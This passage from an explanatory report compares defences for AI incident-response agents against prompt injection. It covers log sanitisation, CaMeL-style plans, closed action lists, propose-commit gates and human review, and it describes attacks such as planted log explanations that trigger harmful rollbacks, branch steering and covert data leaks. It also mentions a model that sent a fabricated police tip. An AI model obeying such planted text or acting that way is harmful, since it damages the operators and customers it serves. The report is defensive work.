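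AIOpsShield then needs a template for each affected record. For structured data such as JSON, a program derives the template directly. For looser log lines, a language model writes a regular expression, a pattern that matches text. To keep the pattern from matching only the marker, the tool gives the model five copies of the line with random characters in the marker's place. The tool then tests the pattern, and if it fails, the model tries again. Visitors can't influence this step because the set-up data contains none of their text. The researchers still recommend that an engineer check the patterns.

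Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates and replaces the marked fields with neutral names. A line from the shop's log would reach the agent like this:

`14:02:11 ERROR catalogue "unknown product" path=Path#7 client=Browser#42`

The same text always gets the same name, so the agent can still see that a single browser string appears in 300 errors. The original record stays in the telemetry store for engineers.

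AIOpsShield's set-up produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the online shop. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. Two detectors, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, missed all of the same planted text, and a third, Data Sentinel, caught 15%. AIOpsShield replaces whatever is in the field, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack as a detector does.

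### Fields and faults the templates miss

A record that matches no template reaches the agent unchanged, so the protection depends on finding every field that outsiders can write to. The test favoured the defence, because the same crawler and request generator both found the fields and carried out the attacks. An adaptive attacker would look for a field those tools had missed, such as one that a service logs only when the card company's system times out.

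Pasquini and colleagues reply that the defender has the advantage because they can read the source code and add missing entry points by hand. That is true at set-up, but the shop puts out 10 to 20 releases a week, and any of them could add or reword an error message, so the shop would have to repeat the set-up with each release. It could also withhold every line that matches no template, but that may hide a new error message that explains the outage.

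AIOpsShield also treats everything except telemetry as trusted, so it doesn't filter false runbooks, suppliers' tickets or malicious tool descriptions. It leaves the numbers in telemetry unchanged, so falsified error counts still reach the agent.

Removing visitors' text had little effect on the agent's work in tests with real faults, where it succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 without it. But all 12 tasks came from two kinds of fault, a misconfigured network port and a missing database user, and an agent can find both without knowing what visitors typed. A checkout that crashes on names with an apostrophe would be harder to diagnose. The agent could tell that Customer#12 triggers the crash and Customer#13 doesn't, but an engineer would have to look up the names to see why.

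Hiding text could do much more harm when the incident is an intrusion. When a visitor tries SQL injection in the search box and adds a note from a supposed administrator, AIOpsShield hides both the note and the database commands that reveal the attack. Pasquini and colleagues tested the defence only on IT operations, so they did not measure this loss. The shop could reduce the problem by running its detection rules on the original line and attaching the result, such as "matches SQL injection rule", to the cleaned version.

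### Planning before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six patterns that let a model read untrusted text but are meant to make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. Each pattern makes the agent less flexible.

- With an action selector, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
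- In plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data. The data can alter what goes into a call but can't add one.
- In map-reduce, a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Another program or model combines the answers.
- In the dual LLM pattern, a privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The privileged model can pass the quarantined model's answers to a tool without seeing them.
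- In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a complete program that calls the tools and the quarantined model.
- Context minimisation removes text that the model no longer needs, such as the user's original request, before the model writes its answer.

An action selector would be useless for diagnosis, because the shop's agent has to see query results. Map-reduce would work better. A separate isolated model could read each log line and report whether it points to a memory fault, so a hostile line could corrupt only the answer about that line. But a visitor can write hundreds of lines, so an attacker could still win a simple majority vote.

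CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends code-then-execute. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the two models stops an attacker from changing the plan but may not protect the data the plan uses. For example, a plan might correctly send an email but take the recipient's address from a hostile document. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the program that runs the plan checks the labels against a policy written as a short piece of ordinary code. The shop could write a policy that rejects any rollback whose release number came from a visitor's text, or any supplier ticket that contains a customer's address.

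These policies can make an agent worse at its tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching them on halved CaMeL's performance on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. But the paper's own agent, which always enforces its rules, performed about as well as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

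Garby and colleagues also found two ways secrets can leak despite CaMeL's labels. In one, a program starts with a public variable set to true and changes it to false only if a customer's balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable secret when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the variable stays true and keeps its public label, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. The other leak comes from a retry loop that the labels don't cover. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

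Both leaks require a plan with the right structure, and a visitor to the shop can't write the plan. Still, the leaks show that CaMeL's labels are not a proven guarantee against data theft. The plan itself is better protected, because the model that writes it never reads the visitor's text.

### Does diagnosis fit a plan written in advance?

Pasquini and colleagues argue that defences based on policies or expected behaviour don't extend easily to open-ended tasks such as incident response. They did not test this, and no published study appears to have tested CaMeL on incident response. Evidence from other tasks supports the claim for unfamiliar faults but not for familiar ones.

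The 14:10 slowdown is a familiar fault. When the alert arrives, a planner that has read no logs could write these steps:

1. Read checkout's memory use, traffic and release history.
2. If memory began to climb within 10 minutes of a new release, roll checkout back to the previous one.
3. If traffic has doubled, run more copies of checkout.
4. Otherwise, call an engineer.

The conditions use only numbers and release times, so no model has to read a visitor's text. The plan can reach only two of the agent's 140 permitted actions.

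Plans can also handle less predictable work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner wrote the entire plan before seeing the screen, including what to do if something unexpected appeared. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run didn't use.

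An unfamiliar fault is harder to plan for, because each finding determines what to look at next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note this problem in a database assistant. If the model can't read the results of its query, it can't judge whether they answer the question.

Letting the agent revise its plan helps only in some cases. The system in *Kaer* (2026), which replans securely, solved the same 8 of 14 tasks with each of two GPT-5.6 models. The unsolved tasks typically required information that was available only during the work, such as where to find the data. The system revised its plan only when a step failed. In one task, the plan included too few sources, but every step reported success, so the system never looked at the others. Similarly, if a fault were in the basket service, an incident response agent could succeed in reading the checkout service's logs and never open the basket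 service's logs.

Fides, a design related to CaMeL, is more flexible because its planner chooses one action at a time, without seeing what the tools return. According to Garby and colleagues, Fides can optionally let through very short answers, such as yes, no or an item from a fixed list, because they give an attacker little room for influence. The shop could have a quarantined model read the logs and report one of five possible causes. That would stop a visitor from supplying a command or an outside address, but the model could still cause the wrong repair by choosing the wrong cause.

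Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering. The attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can supply false data that makes the agent take an existing branch. In their example, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice, and the agent clicks it because plans for web tasks routinely include a step for closing such notices. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the same weakness in a version of CaMeL with several agents. Incident response plans would also be easy to predict, since engineers often respond to errors after a release by rolling it back. If the shop's plan includes rolling back the password service when the logs indicate that its current release is at fault, a planted explanation can still trigger the rollback.

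A stricter design removes the agent's tools when it reads untrusted text. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves that if an agent follows a fixed plan, a hidden instruction can't leak anything the plan wouldn't already reveal, provided the program withdraws every tool the instruction could call no later than the first untrusted read and never restores them. The timing matters because an agent that reads a hostile email before losing its sending tool can send data in between. The proof assumes that each hidden instruction causes a single tool call.

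This approach suits incident response poorly because the agent usually reads the logs before making the repair. Without its repair tools, it becomes an advisory agent. Dongol's proofs also don't cover attacks that make an agent take a harmful action, such as a bad rollback, without leaking data, or agents whose model chooses every call.

The shop could therefore write fixed plans for its most common alerts and use an agent without write access for the rest. The plans would need to rely on measurements wherever possible, because any step that depends on a model's reading of the logs makes branch steering possible again.

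### A closed list of responses

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for security operations centres that limits which responses a model can choose. The model reads a description of an incident and an excerpt from the log, then chooses from a list of intents: block an address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script from the organisation's own templates.

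The model supplies an intent and a target, such as an address or a filename, but never writes the command. A separate program checks that the intent is on the approved list and that the target has the right form, then fills in a command template for Windows, Linux or macOS. It also checks that the finished command uses only approved programs and contains no characters that could start a second command. The planted commands in Shah's LogJack tests would have failed under this design because the model cannot submit its own commands.

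Koutidis and colleagues tested the system on three simulated attacks and required manual approval for every action. The 54 alerts led to 41 proposed actions, none of which took effect.

| Simulated attack | Alerts | Proposed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 address blocks, all with the correct target |
| Remote control of a machine | 14 | One order to stop a process, with the wrong target |
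| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | Four address blocks and no disabled accounts |

Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the system limited the harm from both kinds of mistake. This is convincing for the wrong process, because the model had supplied a target in the wrong form and the check would have rejected it. It is less convincing for the misused account, because the list allows blocking an address. The four blocks could have gone ahead while the account stayed open, and the attacker could have returned from another address. The list also had no effect on the alerts for which the model proposed no action.

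### Why a valid address can still be the wrong address

The address `203.0.113.7` passes a format check because it consists of four numbers from 0 to 255, but the check doesn't show who uses the address. It might belong to an attacker, to a mobile network that 400 customers share, or to the card company's payment system. Blocking the payment system's address would stop every card payment. A process ID or username can also be correctly formatted but refer to the wrong process or account.

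A program needs facts about the organisation to tell these cases apart. The shop could compare the address with a list of its suppliers' addresses and count how many customers ordered from that address that day. Koutidis and colleagues also cap the number of actions in each cycle and require a wait before an action is repeated on the same target. These limits slow an attacker who wants to lock out 30 engineers, but they don't help if a single block cuts off the card company.

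The list leaves out repairs the shop needs. Koutidis and colleagues note that patching and configuration rollbacks would require a longer list or human approval. The hypothetical shop's agent already works from a closed list of 140 actions, including rolling back the password service.

### The filter's false alarms and delay

The system also has an input filter built with NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for screening a language model's inputs and outputs. One model call checks the input for an attack, and another checks the answer for private data. Koutidis and colleagues tested it on 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 harmless log lines.

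| Set-up | Hostile inputs caught | Harmless lines blocked | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the filter | 25.0% | 0% | 0.31 seconds |
| Full filter | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 seconds |
| Full filter after a simple pattern check | 95.0% | 0.1% | 14.11 seconds |
| Small model that sends only suspicious inputs to the full filter | 58.0% | 0% | 0.18 seconds |

The filter is slow because an input that passes needs three model calls in a row. The researchers ran it on a single Apple computer, so it would run faster on better hardware. They consider the delay acceptable when a person reviews the response but too long for something like a login check. Using a small model to save time lost more than a third of the detections.

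The filter blocked only one of the 1,000 harmless lines. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 1,000 of the shop's million lines a day, but one error is too few for a precise estimate, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 to 5,600. Screening one day's logs one line at a time at the median speed would take about 164 days, so the shop would have to screen only what the agent is about to read.

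The 94.5% figure is also weak evidence about false diagnoses. The corpus came from three public collections of jailbreak prompts, and a planted explanation for an outage doesn't resemble a request for forbidden content. The researchers placed these prompts in log lines and disguised some of them, for example with lookalike letters, but did not adapt the attacks to the filter. The filter also checks each request separately, so it could miss an attack spread over several log lines.

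### A gate between the proposal and the change

A propose-commit design splits a repair into two steps. The agent proposes a change in a fixed form, such as "roll back checkout to release 41". A program outside the model, called the gate, then checks the proposal and either carries it out or rejects it. Only the gate holds the credentials for making changes, so the agent can't bypass it.

The gate is a policy engine at the tool layer, like the one Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend. CaMeL's policies and the target checks by Koutidis and colleagues also work at the tool layer. Most published gates are for other kinds of agent, but their rules show what a gate for incident response would need.

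The gate that checks an agent's proposed actions should not rely on the agent's explanation. *PROVISO* (2026) treats everything an agent writes after reading outside text, including its own reasoning, as if it came from outside. If an agent proposes a rollback because "the current release is incompatible", the gate should ignore that explanation and check the release system. A second language model used as the gate would be open to the same deception if it read the same logs.

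A gate should also keep rejecting a bad proposal, however often the agent repeats it. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), the check on changes can send a proposal back for revision twice, after which the next proposal takes effect unchecked. This prevents the agent from getting stuck, but it would let an agent that remains deceived make a bad change. For a production rollback, passing the disputed proposal to an engineer would be safer.

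The gate can require the agent to look at certain evidence before it acts. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes a gate that lets a coding agent read freely but blocks its edits until it has gathered the relevant evidence. The shop could require the agent to check memory use and release history before any rollback, which would address the hasty containments in Barnes's tests. But the agent could read the evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion.

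The facts an agent relies on can change between its proposal and the repair. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares ways for a database to handle this. Checking the facts before the change leaves a short gap in which they may become outdated. A version guard closes the gap by rejecting the change if the records the agent read have since changed. But telemetry changes every second, so a version guard on all of it would reject almost every repair. A predicate guard instead rechecks only a stated condition at the moment of the change, for example that the release the agent wants to replace is still running.

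Finally, the gate must carry out exactly the action it checked. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves an email, but the approval covers any use of the sending tool. A hidden instruction makes the agent send private data under that approval first, and the user's email never goes out. An approval for a rollback should therefore name the service, the current release and the release to restore.

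### Facts the gate can check

A gate can check a fact independently if it has a source for that fact other than the agent and visitors can't easily falsify that source. The table applies this test to claims the shop's agent might make.

| Claim | Independent source | What the gate can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout's current release went live at 13:54 | Release system | Whether this is true |
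| The older release has no known security hole | Engineers' list of vulnerable releases | Whether it is on the list |
| Checkout's memory use has climbed since the release | Memory readings | Whether use has climbed, but not why |
| The failed logins came from this address | Network records | The address, but not the person using it |
| Blocking the address won't affect customers | Recent orders and supplier list | Whether known customers or suppliers use it |
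| The new release caused the slowdown | None | Only whether the timing fits |
| The suspicious request was harmless | None | Nothing, if the only evidence is a note in the log |

The gate can use the engineers' list to reject a rollback to a vulnerable password release without checking whether the planted explanation is true, so making the explanation more convincing doesn't help the attacker.

The attacker can still try to trigger a repair that passes every check. Just after a new password release, a burst of failed logins could make a rollback to the previous, safe release look reasonable. The gate would allow the rollback, and the shop would lose a good release unnecessarily. The gate also can't reject a release over a security hole nobody has found yet.

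Stricter rules block correct repairs too. If the gate allows rollbacks only within an hour of a release, it will reject the right repair for a fault that takes three hours to appear. An engineer can handle such cases, but the outage lasts longer.

Like permissions, a gate can't prevent a false all-clear, because the agent proposes no change.

### The four designs against each attack

The table compares the designs across the main attack classes. Only the result for AIOpsShield against planted telemetry comes from a test with false diagnoses. The other entries are inferences from how each design works when set up correctly.

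| Attack | AIOpsShield | CaMeL | Constrained actions | Propose-commit gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful repair prompted by planted telemetry | Stops it if a template covers the field | Allows only repairs in the plan | Allows only listed repairs | Stops it if independent records rule out the repair |
| Harmful repair prompted by falsified error counts | No protection | Allows only repairs in the plan | Allows only listed repairs | Stops it if independent records rule out the repair |
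| Blocking an address that customers share | No protection | Little protection if the plan includes blocking | No protection, because the address is valid | Stops it if the gate checks recent orders |
| False all-clear | Hides the planted note, but perhaps also signs of the attack | Quarantined model can still give the wrong verdict | Filter may catch crude text | No protection, because there is no proposal |
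| Data theft through an approved channel | Hides private data only in covered fields | Stops it if labels and policies are correct | Filter may catch private data in the answer | Stops it if outgoing messages pass through the gate and it checks the account and content |
| Poisoned runbook | No protection | Limits it if the plan treats the runbook as untrusted data | Allows only listed repairs | Stops it if independent records rule out the repair |
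| Stalled response | Removes some text that could cause a refusal, but doesn't stop alert floods | Quarantined model can still refuse | Limits repeated actions, but the filter adds delay | No protection if the agent never reaches a proposal |

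## Human approval and undoing a wrong action

A gate outside the model can reject a rollback to a release with a known security hole, but it can't determine whether a release caused an outage. Operators usually leave that judgment to an engineer. The engineer's approval adds protection only if it is based on evidence other than the agent's own account. Operators also need a way to recover when the agent and the engineer are both wrong.

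### When approval is an independent check

The chance that an attack leads to a harmful repair is the chance that the agent proposes the repair, multiplied by the chance that the engineer then approves it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that planted text deceives the agent one time in ten. An engineer who has separate evidence and approves one bad proposal in ten lets through one attack in 100. An equally careful engineer who sees only the agent's summary has nothing to check it against, and might approve nine bad proposals in ten, which lets through nine attacks in 100.

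An agent can also make a false diagnosis more believable by adding true details. In the attack that Pasquini and colleagues traced, the agent included the web server's exact version. The version would have been the same whether or not the diagnosis was true, so it didn't support the diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues expect such details to help a harmful repair get past human review, but did not test this on reviewers.

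An engineer, like a gate, needs evidence that neither the agent nor the attacker can write. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and relying on logs written by the systems it acts on. These logs are good evidence of what the agent did, because the release system records a rollback whether or not the agent reports it. They are weaker evidence of why logins are failing, because the password service's log includes usernames, and an attacker can type anything into that field.

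US government guidance from October 2026 recommends that people verify key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A different model may not share the first one's weaknesses, but it still needs evidence other than the planted log line.

### What is known about reviewers

The main experiments on these agents count what the agents proposed or tried to do and end before a person decides whether to allow it, so they can't measure what share of bad repairs an engineer would stop.

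Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, could lead reviewers to catch only a small share of an agent's wrong proposals. If an agent makes 200 proposals a month and two are wrong, an engineer who approves all of them is right 99% of the time and ends most outages sooner than one who checks each proposal. The problem would be hard to detect from the approval rate, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of proposals and a careless one 100%.

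Engineers may also have too many requests to review. BeyondTrust, an identity security company, found that coding agents made about 1.28 million requests to run commands over four weeks, in response to about 132,000 prompts, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. Reviewing each command for 10 seconds would take about 3,600 hours, which is full-time work for 22 people over those four weeks. This is a vendor's figure reported third-hand, and it doesn't show how many of the commands needed approval. Coding agents also run far more commands than an agent that only restarts, scales and rolls back services.

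The shop's engineer could still run out of time. Its agent can finish 48 investigations an hour, so if each ends in a proposal, one engineer has 75 seconds to review each. An attacker can create that workload by triggering alerts. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

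Sending reviewers only the proposals that could do serious harm would save them time. In guidance reported by Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend that high-impact actions go to a person whatever the agent's confidence score, while low-impact actions with high confidence run unattended. Ignoring confidence for serious actions makes sense because a deceived agent can be very confident. But the type of action is a poor guide to its impact. For example, rolling the password service back one release may be harmless, while rolling it back three may reopen a security hole.

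The shop could test its reviewers by occasionally showing them a proposal it knows is wrong. A separate program would discard any of these that they approved. If the reviewers rejected all of 20 test proposals, they might still miss up to 14% of bad ones, at 95% confidence. Rejecting all of 60 would lower that limit to 5%. The test proposals would need to look as convincing as a real attack, or the result would be too optimistic.

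### The same rollback on two approval screens

At 02:05, failed logins at the shop begin to rise. The agent reads a planted explanation and proposes rolling the password service back from release 58 to release 55. The alert wakes an engineer, whose screen shows a short summary and an Approve button. According to the summary, release 58 is incompatible with some customers' browsers, and release 55 works with all of them. The release numbers and the count of failed logins are correct, so the engineer has no obvious reason to refuse.

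A better screen would add four pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Source | What the engineer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Original log line | Password service, with text typed by a visitor | The explanation came from the username field of a failed login |
| Release history | Release system | Release 58 went live six days before the failures began |
| Known flaws | Engineers' list | Releases 53 to 56 have a security hole that release 57 fixed |
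| Health test | Separate program that logs in with a test account every minute | Every test login since 02:00 has succeeded |

The known flaws in release 55 are enough reason to reject it, whatever is causing the failures. The health test shows that people can still log in with release 58, so it may not need any repair. Someone may be guessing passwords, in which case an extra login check would help more than a rollback.

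The health test would miss a fault that affects only customers with old accounts, and an attacker could make the test logins fail by flooding the service with requests. A successful test is therefore stronger evidence against the agent's diagnosis than a failed test is for it.

A separate program should collect the evidence that the engineer reads before approving an action, because an agent that selects the evidence itself can omit or paraphrase a relevant log line. The engineer also needs enough time to read it. Two minutes is reasonable for a proposed password rollback, but at 48 proposals an hour, the engineer would need 96 minutes of reading time per hour.

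Approving a command, checking the evidence for it and checking its effect are separate tasks. An engineer who reads only the command can notice that it names the wrong service or an unexpected release. To judge whether the command is justified, the engineer also needs evidence such as the log line and the release history. After the change, the engineer can find out whether the repair worked by repeating the health test and counting failed logins.

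That last check can miss a security problem. Release 55 would pass the health test because a program with a security hole can still log customers in. After a rollback, the engineer also needs to check whether the release now running has known flaws. The engineer can catch a false all-clear only by checking the evidence.

### Which actions the shop can undo

Reviewers will sometimes approve the wrong action, so it matters whether the shop can undo it. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced guidance on AI agents, written with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The AI company TinyFish quotes the guidance's advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and evaluation methods mature.

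The shop's agent can directly cause only the first two entries in this table. The others could follow if an attacker exploited a bad repair.

| Action or harm | What the shop can restore | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | The service, usually within seconds | Requests in progress and evidence held only in memory |
| Configuration change or rollback | The previous setting or release, if a copy exists | Anything an attacker took or changed in the meantime |
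| Deletion | Data up to the last good backup | Everything recorded since that backup |
| Disclosed data | Control of accounts, by replacing passwords and keys | The secrecy of names, addresses and orders |
| Installed malicious code | A clean machine, rebuilt from a trusted copy | Data the code has already sent out |

A reversible action can still cause permanent harm. Moving the password service from release 55 back to 58 may take a minute, but if an attacker has already used the security hole in release 55 to copy 40,000 customers' login records, the attacker will still have the copies. The shop would have to make all those customers choose new passwords, and any who used the same password elsewhere would remain at risk there. The damage therefore depends on how quickly someone notices the bad rollback, as well as on whether the shop can reverse it.

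Replacing leaked keys can be slow because only the service that issued a key can cancel it. Lebanon24 reports that in October 2026 OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside AI providers had been exposed. Some users reported unauthorised charges of a few hundred dollars to $1,700 in a single night. The account holder has to cancel such a key but may not know that it has leaked.

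The shop also has to keep the agent from reversing the repair. If the planted text is still in the logs and failed logins are still high, the agent may roll the password service back again as soon as the engineer restores release 58. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent without human confirmation when it exceeds a set limit. The shop could set one to trigger when the agent changes the same service twice in an hour.

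Disconnecting the agent's machine may not be enough to contain it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the NIST workshop noted that an agent can reach several connected services. Rittenhouse and Johnson propose revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, disabling its tools and restricting its access to data, all at once.

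### Staged rollout, tested rollback and backups

In a staged rollout, the operator changes a few copies of a service first and compares them with the rest. This limits the damage from a bad repair and tests the diagnosis.

Suppose the password service has 10 copies, each recording 30 failed logins a minute. The shop rolls back one copy to release 57, which has no known hole. If release 58 is causing the failures, that copy should record fewer of them while the other nine stay the same. If an attacker is causing them, all 10 should stay the same. The attacker might stop sending bad requests to make the rollback look successful, but then all 10 copies would record fewer failures. To reduce failures on only the rolled-back copy, the attacker would have to know which copy handled each request, so the shop shouldn't reveal that in its replies.

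A staged rollout gives much less protection against a security hole. If the changed copy ran release 55 and requests went to copies at random, each request would have a 10% chance of reaching it. An attacker who sent 20 requests would have an 88% chance of reaching the vulnerable copy at least once. Staging also takes time, and during a complete outage the shop may not want to wait 10 minutes to compare copies.

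Rollbacks need testing too, because a new release sometimes changes how a service stores its data, and an older release may not be able to read the new format. Before each release, the shop could test this by upgrading a copy of the service with realistic data and then rolling it back. Otherwise, it might find out only during an outage that a rollback fails.

To undo a deletion, the shop needs backups that the agent can't delete. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend immutable backups, which nobody can alter, in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. Their recommendation is not an experimental result. How much the shop can recover also depends on when it last made a backup. If it makes one at 03:00 and an attacker deletes the order database at 14:00, the shop loses 11 hours of orders unless it has another record of them.

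If malicious code arrived a week ago, last night's backup probably contains it, and an immutable backup preserves it. The shop therefore needs copies from before the attack, but an attack may go unnoticed for a long time. TechRadar reports that Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia. The oldest of the shop's five earlier releases is only about five to ten weeks old, so if the shop took 72 days to notice an attack, every release it still had could date from after the attack.

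### The October 2026 practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, gives guidance on many of these recovery steps. Its 10 practices for "super intelligence" agents cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

The practices are voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA said the focus is mainly on unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. A lawyer predicts in National Law Review that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, but this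 is not a legal requirement.

The document's central term, "control incident", fits the shop's problem poorly. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. NIST, NSA and CISA count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed by the attacker, so they don't treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. A rollback prompted by a planted recommendation would therefore probably fall outside the definition. An agent's own mistaken rollback could too, because the shop had given the agent permission to roll back services.

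Falsified error counts are harder to classify because they mislead the agent but contain no instructions. The shop may not know the cause when it has to respond, so it could follow the same recovery steps for all three cases and classify the incident later.

Several of the preparation practices from NIST, NSA and CISA would help the shop. The agencies ask organisations to limit access to what the task requires, send network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build ways to block or stop an agent quickly. They also ask organisations to decide in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, set criteria for judging an incident's severity, and run drills. They recommend testing the controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI systems only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems.

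During the response, organisations should shut down the affected agent, revoke any credentials it accessed, pause similar agents and rebuild compromised environments, according to National Law Review. They should also keep tamper-resistant logs that include actions the controls rejected. A customer of a hosted agent can't do all of this alone, because some steps, such as preserving the model's weights, are up to the provider. The customer can keep its own release history and access logs. TechRadar criticises the document for leaving identity systems and access tokens out of its list of layers to monitor.

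Before restarting an agent, an organisation should rebuild it from verified copies of the model, software and tool settings. It should confirm that monitoring, network limits, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. It should then record the decision to resume and the residual risk it has accepted.

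A single replay may give false reassurance because, as ExecutiveGov notes, an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions. If the shop's agent still made the bad rollback in 20% of runs, one replay would have an 80% chance of missing the problem, and the shop would need 14 independent replays to bring that chance below 5%. A fixed rule is easier to test. If the gate applies the same rule to the same list of vulnerable releases every time, the shop can submit the rollback to release 55 directly to the gate, and one test will show whether the gate blocks it.
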